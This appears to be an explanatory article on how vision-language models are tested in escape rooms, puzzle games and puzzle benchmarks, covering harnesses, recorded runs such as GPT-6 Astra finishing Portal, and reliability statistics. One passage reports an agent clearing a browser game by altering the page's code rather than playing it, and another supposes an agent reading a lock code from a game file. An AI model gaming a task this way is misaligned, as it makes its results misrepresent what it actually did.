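# Vision-language models in escape rooms and other interactive puzzles: what the results show about capability

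## How an image-reading language model plays an escape room

A vision-language model, which many papers call a multimodal model, is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. The large general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all vision-language models. In an escape room, players start in a locked room and get out by searching it, collecting objects and solving puzzles. Since early 2025, research groups have tested vision-language models in simulated escape rooms, and others have tested them on puzzle video games and unfamiliar grid games. In each case the model receives an image, chooses an action and receives a new image. These games require several abilities at once, which makes them attractive as tests but also makes the results hard to interpret, since a model that doesn't escape may have failed for any of several reasons.

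### From a picture to tokens

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, converts each token into a list of numbers, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token from all the previous ones. To show it a picture, engineers have to turn the picture into lists of numbers of the same kind. The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual method. Software cuts the image into small square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A component called the visual encoder then adjusts each list based on all the others, so that the numbers for a patch of brown wood reflect that it is part of a table. A connecting layer passes the adjusted lists, called visual tokens, to the language model, which predicts its answer from the picture and the words together.

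According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The resulting grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches, is then averaged over neighbouring patches down to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. A key that covers 20 pixels when seen from the doorway shares its token with the tabletop around it, and the averaging may obscure it. A player who can move can solve this by walking up to the table. Other models use different sizes.

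### Misreading and misreasoning

Suppose a note on the wall has the code 4068 on it. One agent works out which lock the code opens but misreads it as 4063. Another reads the code correctly but types it into the wrong lock. The door stays shut in both cases, so a record of only successes and failures doesn't show which mistake the agent made.

Researchers separate failures to see from failures to know by changing what the model sees or reads. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) did this with factual questions about photographs. A model placed Mukden Palace in Beijing, and asking it to identify the building showed that it had mistaken the palace for the Forbidden City. A model shown a pale tussock moth recognised the species but placed its native range on the east coast of North America instead of in Europe and Asia. In a third kind of error, a model answered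 incorrectly from the picture but correctly once the question named the thing pictured, so it had the fact but did not retrieve it from the image. The study tested only four small open models, and the mix of errors could well differ in larger ones.

In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) asked models physics and geometry questions with a diagram, then again with a human-written description in its place. If a model failed a problem with the diagram but solved it with the description, they counted the failure as one of reading. The share of such failures depended heavily on the model. Given correct descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved more than half of the physics problems it had failed, while Llama 4 Maverick solved very few of those it had failed. Adding a diagram also made every model fail some problems that it had solved from the text alone. One limitation is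 that whoever writes a description decides what to include, so replacing the diagram may remove some of the reasoning as well as the reading.

Those models date from 2025, but newer ones still have the problem. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one recent model had already got wrong, so the 73% describes the errors that remain and is little guide to how often models misread pictures in ordinary use.

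### The loop and the software around it

A model by itself answers once and stops, so to play a game it has to run in a loop in which it observes, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. A model run this way is called an agent.

In a simple escape room with a note, a locked box and a door, a program draws what a player would see from the middle of the floor and sends the picture to the model, along with the goal and the permitted actions. The model replies with an action, such as turning 90 degrees to the right. The program carries out the turn and sends back the new view, a line of text about what happened and a list of what the player is carrying. The new view shows the note on a table. The model's next actions are to move forward, read the note, turn towards the box and enter the number from the note. (*EscapeCraft* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had the model give its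 reasons for every action, so that researchers could compare what it intended with what it did.) The exchange continues until the door opens, the model runs out of steps or another stopping rule applies. Each attempt, from the first picture to the end, is called an episode.

The model keeps nothing between replies. It "remembers" a drawer it opened ten steps ago only because the program connecting it to the game mentions the drawer in the latest message. Researchers call this program the harness, or scaffold. It controls what the model sees, what it remembers, which tools it has and how its actions take effect. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, therefore says that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together.

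Perhaps the most important of these decisions is whether the model has to read an image. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness for four video games that could send the model a screenshot with grid lines and coordinates drawn over it. The harness could also take the layout directly from the game's data and send a list with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". An agent that plays from the list is unlikely to misread the board, so its score is evidence about its planning but not its vision, even if the underlying model accepts images.

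An agent's memory depends partly on its harness, the software that connects the model to the game. *VisEscape* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave its basic agent only the last 20 observations and actions, so the agent lost any older clue that wasn't saved elsewhere. A harness can save such clues in notes. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares two harnesses for Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. The basic one passes on the growing conversation, while the other maintains a six-section scratchpad and a database of landmarks, which it updates through a separate call to the model every five steps. The second harness also supplies a longer game guide and strategic advice for the current floor, so a better result with it could come from the memory or from the guidance. The most useful kind of support also depends on the game. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) found a text version of the board more useful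 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, and memory more useful in the number game 2048.

Harnesses also differ in how the model chooses actions. Some ask it to name a distance and an angle, while others offer a menu of currently available actions. A menu can reveal what matters in the room, since an entry for turning on the laptop is a strong hint that the laptop is important. Tools can change the task even more. If the agent can write and run code, it can use a search program on a Sokoban level. The *GlyphBench* harnesses prevent this by allowing only one ordinary game action per turn.

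Finally, the harness and the game together determine whether time stops while the model thinks. Many simulated rooms, including those of Lim and colleagues, stay frozen until the agent acts. A model can therefore spend several minutes on a single step without penalty, unlike people in a real escape room, who play against a clock.

### What a room demands

The writer of a question about a single picture has already chosen a view that contains the answer, and the question points to the part that matters. This leaves the model less to find for itself, and the test ends after one reply.

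In an escape room, the agent may be told only to get out. It isn't shown the useful objects or told what to look for, so it has to guess where they are likely to be, move and turn until it can see them, and judge whether it is close enough to reach them. It also has to set its own intermediate goals, such as finding a key it hasn't been told about, keep track of what it carries, and recognise when an object becomes useful. Wang and colleagues list much the same abilities for their rooms and add reasoning over a long sequence of images and text.

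Early games of this kind were text adventures such as *Zork* (1980), which described rooms in prose and took typed commands. Researchers later used TextWorld, an environment for text games, to test language agents. The direct predecessor of the visual rooms was *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, December 2024), which presented 36 escape games entirely in text, each requiring at least 40 actions. Wang and colleagues object that some of what a player sees is hard to put into words, such as how far to turn to bring an object into view.

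*EscapeBench* shows what linking clues involves. In one puzzle, the player has a licence plate that reads "May California 2011", a magazine marked "CA 06" and a lock that takes eight digits. May becomes 05, and 06 replaces California because CA is its abbreviation, so the code is 05062011. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had all the pieces but joined them in the wrong order, as 05201106. There was no picture to misread, so the error was in the reasoning. Other puzzles require using an object in an unusual way, such as loosening the rusty zip of a handbag with a bar of soap.

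Small errors add up over a long sequence of steps. If an agent needs ten clues, looks at each one once, and has an independent 95% chance of reading each correctly, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Unlike a single question, though, an escape room gives the agent a chance to correct its mistakes. A wrong code leaves the lock shut, and an agent that notices can go back and reread the note. Recovering from errors is as much a part of the game as deduction, and an agent that keeps entering the same wrong code has failed at recovery even if it is good at solving ciphers.

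### What an escape is evidence for

If the agent escapes the room, its success is much stronger evidence for some claims about the model than for others. An observer might conclude that the model can solve this room, that it reasons well in general, or that it would be risky to deploy with access to real accounts and systems.

A model's capability is what it can do when asked or helped, including whether it can solve the room. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly. An agent that opens a combination lock in three episodes out of four plainly has the capability to open it. Over three independent episodes, its chance of opening the lock at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while its chance of opening it every time is 0.75³, or about 42%. A single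 recorded escape is evidence about the first number, but someone who wants to rely on the agent needs the second, which Kelly and colleagues would count towards the reliability floor rather than the capability ceiling.

Failure is ambiguous too, because it may reflect a set-up with poor elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to perform as well as it can. When Lim and colleagues added organised notes and made the agent reason before and after each action, several models that had never left a room began to do so, though the models themselves were unchanged. Failure in a minimal set-up is therefore weak evidence of inability. But if a hint names the next step, part of the success is due to whoever wrote the hint.

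The claim about general reasoning depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. For an escape room, these might be reasoning, leaving the room and the escape rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent gets out. The task may not represent the phenomenon well, or the metric may not score the task properly. Wang and colleagues saw agents pick up a key by accident while aiming at a television, which would count as successful reasoning if the metric were simply the number of keys collected. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only about half came with any evidence of construct validity. For escape rooms, useful evidence would be scores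 that correlate with scores on other reasoning tests, and more strongly than with scores on tests of visual perception alone.

Risk also depends on propensity, which is what a model tends to do unprompted rather than what it can do. Suppose the code for the lock is also stored in a file on the computer that runs the game. Being able to find and read the file is a capability, while reading it when told to play the game, without any suggestion to look there, would show a propensity. An ordinary simulated room tells the agent to get out and contains no such file, so an escape is almost no evidence of whether the model would take this shortcut.

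## Single recorded successes

The simplest evidence that a vision-language model can play puzzle games is a recording of one doing so. Two such recordings appeared within days of 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence. Some coverage then treated the recordings as confirmation. They are much better evidence for narrower claims, but a short video leaves out the conditions needed to determine which claims it supports.

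### Portal

Valve's 2007 puzzle game *Portal* resembles an escape room. The player has to get out of a series of closed test chambers using a device that opens two linked portals on certain surfaces. Whatever falls into one portal comes out of the other at the same speed, so a player who drops into a portal at the bottom of a pit can shoot out of one on a wall and clear a gap too wide to jump.

On 4 September an enthusiast who posts as cozyblaze connected Astra to the game and told it to finish. Astra reached the credits 23 hours and 43 minutes later. As Stegmüller notes in *Nach über 23 Stunden durchgespielt*, the claim rests on cozyblaze's own account, but cozyblaze also published the code, the settings and cleaned logs of the session.

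*Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own* (Rocky, 2026) describes the set-up from those notes. At the start of each turn, the harness froze the game and sent the model a screenshot 360 pixels high, the character's exact coordinates and the camera angle. Astra replied with a plan that specified how far to turn, how long to hold each key, and when to jump, crouch, pick something up or fire a portal. A plan could contain up to 1,000 steps, or about 99 seconds of play. The harness then unfroze the game and carried out the plan. Astra ran at its highest reasoning setting, with no web search and no command line. Cozyblaze gave it no walkthrough or hints, and sent a new instruction only after the game was over, to let the credits play. The session stopped once, when OpenAI's service ran short of capacity, and continued in a faster mode.

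The run took 3,336 tool calls, which are requests from the model to the software around it. It would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's list price, but according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*), cozyblaze's $200 subscription covered it. About 98% of the 434.8 million tokens were input that OpenAI's servers had already processed on earlier calls. The video lasts about two hours with the pauses cut out, so each call produced about two seconds of play on average, with Astra mostly moving a little and then looking again.

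Freezing the game meant that Astra never had to react quickly, even to *Portal*'s moving platforms or the countdown in its final fight. Astra could also compare successive coordinates to tell how far it had walked and whether it had run into a wall, which a human player has to judge from the screen. The coordinates covered only its own character, so it still had to find the buttons, ledges and usable walls in the screenshots. The run is therefore good evidence that Astra can plan and carry out movements in three dimensions, but weaker evidence that it can work out from a picture where it is standing.

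The technology site tbreak also objected that players have documented *Portal*'s rooms and solutions extensively, so finishing the game doesn't show that Astra could solve an unfamiliar one. According to Tenten's guide for developers, OpenAI lists Astra's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, when *Portal* walkthroughs had been online for almost two decades. Astra couldn't look up a solution during the run because web search was turned off, but it could still have used one from its training data.

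Memory alone would not have been enough, though. A walkthrough may include the instruction to put a portal on the far wall, but it won't include the angle of the turn or the moment to jump. Astra also does well when it has no walkthrough to remember. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games designed to be unfamiliar, it needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The *Portal* run doesn't show how much of Astra's success there came from memory. Running the same harness on chambers built after April 2026 would be a fairly easy way to find out.

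### The 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot"

"I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal, parodies the CAPTCHA, the test websites use to tell people from software. Its 48 levels include finding hidden symbols in the dark with the mouse, parking a self-driving car, playing chess against Deep Blue and keeping up with a dance game, according to *CAPTCHA 驗證機制面臨過時危機 OpenAI GPT-6 Astra 零失誤全通 48 關人機測試* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. On 7 September Sharif Shameem, who works at OpenAI, posted a video with a one-sentence announcement that Astra had beaten all 48.

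The claim became stronger as others repeated it. In its headline, unwire.hk reported that Astra cleared the game with zero mistakes, while Shameem had written only that it beat the levels. The Korean broadcaster SBS, in *AI, 48단계 '인간 증명' 테스트 통과…로봇 구별 무력화*, said most of the levels were tests that websites actually use, although Agarwal made the game as a joke.

The run would be strong evidence that Astra is reliable on each level only if it made no mistakes. A model with a 90% chance of passing each level on any one try would get through all 48 without an error in only about 0.6% of runs (0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.006). If the same model could try each level up to three times, its chance of passing a level would rise to 99.9%, and it would clear the whole game in about 95% of runs. Shameem's sentence could describe either kind of run, and he gave no number of tries, time or cost with it.

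Another agent, an AI assistant called Tag that ran on the agent platform OpenClaw, had already beaten all 48 levels in March 2026. It did so by reading and changing the web page's code, so it never had to find the symbols or park the car. Tag and Astra would get the same score if judged only by the final result. According to unwire.hk, Astra used the normal interface and relied on what it could see. A video of the screen can only partly support this, because the cursor moves the same way whether the model found its target in a screenshot or in the page's code. A log of the model's inputs and tool calls would show which it used.

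Some of the levels may not need much vision. In a Hacker News discussion of the game a year earlier, one player posted a short script that plays the dance level automatically, checking for notes 50 times a second and pressing the keys. Another thought that drawing an accurate circle was much easier for a bot than for a person. The 48 levels are therefore a mixture of tasks, some of which are hard for people mainly because their hands are slow and unsteady. The script and Tag's run were also public before Astra's knowledge cutoff.

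unwire.hk concluded that Astra's cognition and control are now close to human level. The run is some evidence about control, since Astra parked a car and played a rhythm game through an ordinary browser, tasks that were very hard for agents not long ago. But Shameem's post has no human scores for the same levels, so it doesn't support a comparison with people.

### When the picture isn't needed

A model can also succeed through an ability other than the one the puzzle seems to test. In *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (2026), a post on the blog Math Misery?, Manan Shah gave chatbots a picture of a honeycomb board with a number in each of its 91 cells. The solver must enter at the top right, leave at the bottom left and use every cell except the centre exactly once. The route must also divide into consecutive paths that each add up to 20. The 90 usable numbers add up to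 600, so any solution has exactly 30 paths.

Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, solved the maze in the ordinary web chat. But Shah's prompt also listed all the numbers row by row, described where the entrance and exit were, explained the coordinates and gave an example of a legal first path, so the picture wasn't needed to solve the puzzle. Fable then wrote a program in C and returned a valid solution. This showed that it could turn a page of rules into a correct search program, which is useful and arguably more practical than tracing the maze by eye.

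Shah also tried ChatGPT, which gave up. He suspected it had run out of time and noted that he didn't pay for the full version of every model, so the failure is weak evidence that ChatGPT couldn't solve the maze.

To find out which ability produced Fable's solution, Shah would have had to test it with the picture alone and with the typed board alone, each with and without permission to run code. If Fable succeeded from the picture without code, that would be evidence that it could both read the picture and reason about the puzzle.

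### When a person steers

People have used selected examples as evidence of what vision-language models can do since the first widely used ones. OpenAI began to release GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in September 2023, and early users posted many of their trials on social media. In one, a user photographed a pole covered in parking signs, gave the day and time, and asked whether parking was allowed. The model correctly replied that the user could park for one hour from 4 p.m. The DeepLearning.AI article *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes* (2023) described the trials as impressive but cherry-picked, and noted that nobody yet knew how reliably the model could perform such tasks.

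Yang, Li and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) were open about selecting their examples in *The Dawn of LMMs*, a long collection of tasks for GPT-4V. The tasks closest to an escape room were operating a coffee machine and finding the way around indoors. The researchers warned that some of the harder cases might work only with specially designed prompts, and that the abilities shown might not carry over to other samples. They wanted to record abilities that others might have overlooked "after a few unsuccessful trials". To reduce the chance that the model was repeating memorised answers, they wrote new questions and tried to use pictures that were either not online or dated from after April 2023. This is a sensible way to find out what a new model might be able to do, but it gives no estimate of how often the model will do it.

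In other trials a person took part throughout. Noever and Noever (2023), in *Visual AI and Linguistic Intelligence Through Steerability and Composability*, guided GPT-4V through 14 tasks, from designing Lego models to analysing satellite images, in 800 exchanges. They counted a task as a success if the model completed it over repeated responses, and their logs recorded the user's corrections. They gave their highest difficulty rating to a task in which the model played a game by itself. They predicted this difficulty from the number of reasoning steps, the memory required and the complexity of the result, rather than measuring how often the model failed.

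A person's corrections can greatly raise a model's success rate. If a model working alone gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time, it finishes without an error in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of attempts. If a person points out every mistake, without explaining how to fix it, and lets the same model retry that step once, its chance of getting each step right rises to 96%, and it finishes in 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, of attempts.

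No named person seems to have given a dated account of a vision-language model helping a group out of a physical escape room. Any such account would raise the same difficulty, because the players would decide which clues to photograph and when to ask for help, and so would do most of the searching themselves.

### The arithmetic of selection

People post a demonstration because it worked. Suppose a model escapes from a particular room in 10% of attempts. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success to post is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

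A viewer of the video may want to know whether the model escapes 10% of the time or 90% of the time. If the poster announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, that is good evidence for the better model, which is nine times as likely to produce the success. If the poster makes 20 attempts and shows only a success, the better model is almost certain to produce one, but the worse model also has an 88% chance. The ratio falls from 9 to about 1.14, so a video that looks the same hardly helps the viewer tell the two models apart.

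This can happen even when everyone reports honestly. If 200 people each try a task once and the model succeeds 1% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will see it succeed and can truthfully report that it worked on the first try.

Cozyblaze started the *Portal* run the day after OpenAI released the model, and the run took nearly 24 hours. That left time for at most one earlier attempt of the same length, unless cozyblaze ran several at once or had access before the release. The dates therefore limit selection among cozyblaze's own attempts, but not selection among people and games. Other enthusiasts may well have tried Astra on other games that week, and a run that got stuck early would not have made the news.

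Selection also does not affect the most basic claim, which is that the model can do the task. The calculation assumes independent attempts with some chance of success, but a model that misreads the same essential clue every time will fail all 20 attempts and leave no success to record. A genuine success therefore proves that the model can do the task with this harness and this amount of help, however many failures came before it. One completed run of *Portal* is enough to show that a language model can finish the game with such a set-up.

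A single recorded success does not establish that a model is reliable, even if the attempt was the only one and was announced in advance. A model with a 5% success rate would have a one in 20 chance of succeeding, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only success rates below 5%. Ten successes in ten announced attempts would rule out rates below about 74%.

### What a demonstration has to record

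The most important things to report with a recorded success are the number of attempts, including abandoned ones, and the rule for what counts as success. Ideally, the poster sets both before starting. For a game with many levels, the count has to include retries within the run, because passing 48 levels on the first try is a very different result from passing them after 200 tries.

The record also needs to include the exact model, its reasoning setting and the date, since companies update models under the same name and a result can be out of date within months. Shah named Fable 5.1 but wrote only "ChatGPT" for the model that gave up, so nobody can repeat that half of his test.

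Viewers need to know everything the model received and every tool it could use. For *Portal*, that includes the coordinates and the pauses as well as the screenshots, and for the HexSum maze, the typed board and the ability to run code. Shah published his full prompt and asked readers to use it unchanged. Publishing a prompt takes little effort, and in this case it lets anyone see that the picture was unnecessary. Whoever posts the recording should also list every human contribution, including hints, corrections and restarting a crashed session.

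To judge whether the model may have seen the puzzle before, a viewer needs to know when the puzzle became public and when the model's training knowledge ends. It is better still to use a puzzle newer than the model, or an old one whose codes and layout have been changed in a way that alters the solution.

Finally, someone other than the poster has to be able to check all this, which requires the full log and not just the highlights. Cozyblaze did better on this than most people who post such videos, even though Tom's Hardware reported cozyblaze as saying that nobody should treat the run as a benchmark. The complete streams last about 24 hours, and together with the session logs they should let a reader count how many plans Astra needed in each chamber and how many failed.

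## Puzzle collections answered from still images

Researchers can avoid many of the problems with recorded successes by choosing hundreds of puzzles in advance and reporting how many a model solves. In the usual design, the model receives a picture and a question and returns one answer. It takes no actions and has no earlier steps to track, so the score depends on little besides the model and the wording of the prompt. Kelly and colleagues restricted *Humanity's First Exam* to single questions for this reason.

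The main advantage of these collections is sample size. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test on 119 Chinese chess positions, shows how much this matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 22.1% of its attempts. When the researchers recalculated its score from random subsets of ten positions, the middle 95% of scores ranged from 3.3% to 43.3%. With subsets of 100, they ranged from 19.7% to 24.3%. Scores on new sets of 100 positions would vary considerably more, because each of these subsets contained most of the original 119.

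Marking is also simple, since a program can compare each answer with a key. But the puzzles don't test search, trial and error, or memory, so a model could do well at close reading and deduction and still be very bad at escaping a room.

### EnigmaEval

In a puzzle hunt, teams solve elaborate puzzles that often come without instructions, and the answer to each is usually a word or phrase. Scale AI's *EnigmaEval* collects such puzzles from eight sources. It originally had 1,184 puzzles, and the current public version has 1,161. About 80% are "normal" puzzles from events such as Puzzled Pint, a monthly pub night where a team of beginners should finish about seven puzzles in under two hours. The "hard" puzzles come from events such as the MIT Mystery Hunt. They take five or more complex steps, and solvers get little confirmation that they are on the right track.

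Scale AI offers each puzzle both as the original pages and as a human transcription with the text and images in a standard layout. If a model solves a puzzle only from the transcription, it probably failed to read the original pages. If it fails with both, it may have misread a picture, since the transcriptions still contain them, or it may have read everything correctly and not worked out what to do.

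In the first results, from early 2025, OpenAI's o1 did best, solving 7.05% of the normal puzzles and none of the hard ones, while GPT-4o solved 1% of the normal puzzles. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved any hard puzzles, and its average of 0.14% over three runs amounts to solving one of the 235 puzzles once. By 23 July 2025 the best score on the two sets combined was 13.09%, compared with 5.65% for o1.

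The top score has since tripled. Claude Fable 5 leads Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* leaderboard with 39.28%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 37.12% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 36.78%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance. The leaderboard has an update notice from 23 July 2026 but no dates for individual scores. Its top five doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the best current models may well do better.

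It's less clear how much models have improved on the hard puzzles. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, frontier models still score near zero on them, but its description of the benchmark gives no figures. If Fable 5 also scores near zero on the hard puzzles, it must solve about half of the normal ones to reach 39% overall.

That would be impressive for a model working alone on puzzles meant for teams. But Scale AI left out puzzles with audio, video or interactive parts, so the score covers only puzzles that can be printed on a page.

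### The Jumping Reasoning Curve

Simpler puzzles make it easier to find out why a model fails. *The Jumping Reasoning Curve?* (Toh, Chia and colleagues, 2025) tests seven OpenAI models on two collections. PuzzleVQA has 2,000 pattern puzzles about colours, numbers, shapes and sizes. AlgoPuzzleVQA has 100 versions of each of 18 puzzles that require a procedure, such as the Tower of Hanoi or measuring water with jugs.

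The researchers also ran the pattern puzzles with an accurate description of the picture added to the prompt, and then with both the description and an explanation of the pattern's rule. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models when they had to write the answer themselves. For o1, o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, the scores are from the highest reasoning setting.

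| Model | Pattern puzzles | With description | With description and rule | Algorithmic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 38.5 | 68.7 | 85.8 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8 | 70.1 | 89.8 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 63.6 | 80.2 | 92.5 | 26.1 |
| o1 | 66.2 | 88.7 | 94.8 | 32.2 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 42.8 |
| o4-mini | 80.3 | 90.0 | 94.2 | 45.1 |

Scores on the pattern puzzles more than doubled between GPT-4-Turbo and o4-mini, which came out in April 2025. Both o3 and o4-mini beat the non-reasoning models by a huge margin. Toh and colleagues say this of reasoning models in general, but o1 scored less than three points higher on these puzzles than GPT-4.5, which doesn't reason at length before answering. Reasoning first was therefore not enough by itself to produce the jump.

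Toh and colleagues conclude that perception is a primary bottleneck and that working out the rule is a separate one. The newer model, o4-mini, made far fewer errors than GPT-4-Turbo, but the description eliminated about half of the errors for each, so a similar share came from the picture. Some of this gain may come from having the important features singled out in the description, as with the diagrams that Jaiswal and colleagues replaced with text.

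The averages also combine different kinds of failure. On puzzles about size, o4-mini went from 79.5% to 100% once it had the description, so its errors there probably all came from misreading the image. On puzzles about shapes, the description did not help (57% without it and 54% with it), but adding the rule raised the score to 94%. In one category, which combines numbers and sizes, o4-mini did worse with the rule than with the description alone, which is hard to explain if seeing and reasoning are completely separate stages.

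Scores also depended on the form of the answer. On the clock puzzles, o4-mini got 91% right when it could choose from a list of options, but only 13% when it had to write the time itself. A rough impression of where the hands point may be enough to eliminate the wrong options. A combination lock doesn't come with a list of options, so the open-ended scores are the better guide to escape rooms.

Some results look odd enough to cast doubt on the scores for individual puzzles. On the open-ended map-colouring puzzle, GPT-4o got 22% and o4-mini only 1%. Toh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of combinatorial reasoning, but this doesn't explain why GPT-4o, the weaker model, did better. A wrong answer key could produce the same results, and so could a question that the strongest models all understood differently from its writers. Because all 100 map questions are versions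 of one puzzle, a single such flaw could affect them all.

### Puzzles from television escape rooms

*Big Escape Benchmark* (Tang and Sun, 2025) takes its puzzles from television, mainly the Chinese escape-room show *The Great Escape* and the British quiz *The 1% Club*. Software transcribed the programmes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched the dialogue for each puzzle, its clues and the final answer, producing 1,056 candidates. Human reviewers then corrected the questions, added missing pictures, and removed puzzles that had no clear solution or required the player to handle objects, which left 252 questions. In one, the model gets a photograph and a floor plan of the host's bungalow and has to work out which room the host left the light on in.

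The prompt described the task as an escape-room game but also listed the clues, so the model did not have to find them. Finding clues takes up much of the television show.

Among the models that accept images, o4-mini did best, with 40.5% on a single try. The human baseline was 61.7%, from three science and engineering undergraduates whom Tang and Sun call experts. They had five minutes per question and no outside tools. Because the group was so small, other people could do noticeably better or worse.

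Both figures are averages over four subsets, and the gap between o4-mini and the students varied enormously among them:

| Subset | o4-mini | Students |
|---|---|---|
| English, text only | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| English, with pictures | 47.6% | 61.0% |
| Chinese, text only | 29.6% | 62.7% |
| Chinese, with pictures | 10.8% | 46.6% |

All the Chinese questions come from *The Great Escape*, while 125 of the 139 English ones come from *The 1% Club*. Comparing the two languages therefore also means comparing an escape-room show with a quiz, and o4-mini was much further behind people on the escape-room questions. Those puzzles may be harder for models, or they may depend on details of the set that the students could guess and the models could not. The pictures can't be the main reason for the wider gap, since it was about as wide on the Chinese questions without them. Language alone probably isn't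 the reason either, since a version of Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, also did much worse in Chinese than in English, scoring 6.4% and 28.5% on the questions with pictures.

Tang and Sun also classified the mistakes of three models. On the text-only questions, between 86% and 92% of the mistakes were reasoning errors, most often because the model had chosen the wrong approach from the start. Reasoning errors were also the most common mistakes on questions with pictures, although weaker models misread pictures nearly as often, or more often.

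Both o4-mini and the students did better with extra guesses. With five tries per question, o4-mini found the answer to 55.7% of the questions and the students to 76.3%. Neither the single-try score nor the five-try score quite matches an escape room, where players can usually enter several codes and find out after each one whether it worked.

### Right once and right every time

Two models with the same accuracy on a single try can differ in consistency. Suppose both take the same ten-question test many times. One always answers the same nine questions correctly and always fails the tenth. The other has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. Both have a single-try accuracy of 90%. Over four tries, the steady model answers 90% of the questions correctly every time, while the erratic one does so for only about 66% (0.9⁴). If one success in four tries is enough, the order reverses,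 and the steady model scores 90% while the erratic one scores 99.99%.

Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this difference. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four closely related questions. The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. On the strictest measure, a model passed a family only if it answered all four variants correctly on repeated tries. The five models averaged 85.8% on that measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They evidently have the abilities that the questions require but don't always use them successfully.

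Their errors, however, were concentrated in a minority of families, roughly 10 to 27 of the 136 for the five best models. If passing a family takes 16 correct answers, four to each variant, a model that is right 97% of the time with independent errors would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the families. The actual average is much higher. Someone who knew which kinds of question a model fails could rely on it for the rest.

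The difference between solving a task once and solving it reliably can be much larger on long tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% of them every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single-try accuracy and second on completing a task in all 20 attempts, so ranking models by single-try accuracy can mislead anyone who needs a dependable agent. These tasks were office workflows rather than puzzles, but small errors add up in both.

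Measuring consistency takes even more questions than measuring accuracy. In the Chinese chess test, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on all three tries for 5.9% of the positions. About half of the random subsets of ten positions included none of these, so the model's consistency score on them was zero.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, but only 58% of the exam's questions (316 of 544) have a picture, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. In 31% of the wrong answers the model misjudged a position, direction or path, and in 23% it miscounted objects. For one question, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, which a person can do just by looking carefully at five letters.

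Tang and Sun found mostly reasoning errors, but the two teams chose very different questions. Kelly and colleagues wanted tasks that require almost no reasoning beyond common sense, so a good model has few ways to fail other than misreading the picture. Tang and Sun's television puzzles require an insight, which a model can miss even after reading everything correctly. The share of errors due to vision therefore depends on the puzzles as much as on the models, and neither team's figure can be applied to an escape room.

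Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one recent model had already failed, so scores on everyday questions would presumably be higher than 85.8%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which introduces 2,876 short-answer questions about pictures, argues that researchers should instead establish what people can solve without regard to how models perform. This makes it easier to measure how often models fail at questions people find easy, but it also means including many questions that no longer distinguish between the best models.

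### Puzzles the models may have seen

As with *Portal*, a model may have seen the solutions in its training data, a problem known as leakage or contamination. This is particularly serious for puzzle hunts, because organisers often publish full solutions afterwards. Scale AI collected the solution documents for EnigmaEval as well as the puzzles, which it took from their original online archives. It initially kept this collection private and removed source names from the transcriptions. This kept the compiled questions and answers out of training data, but the original web pages were still publicly available.

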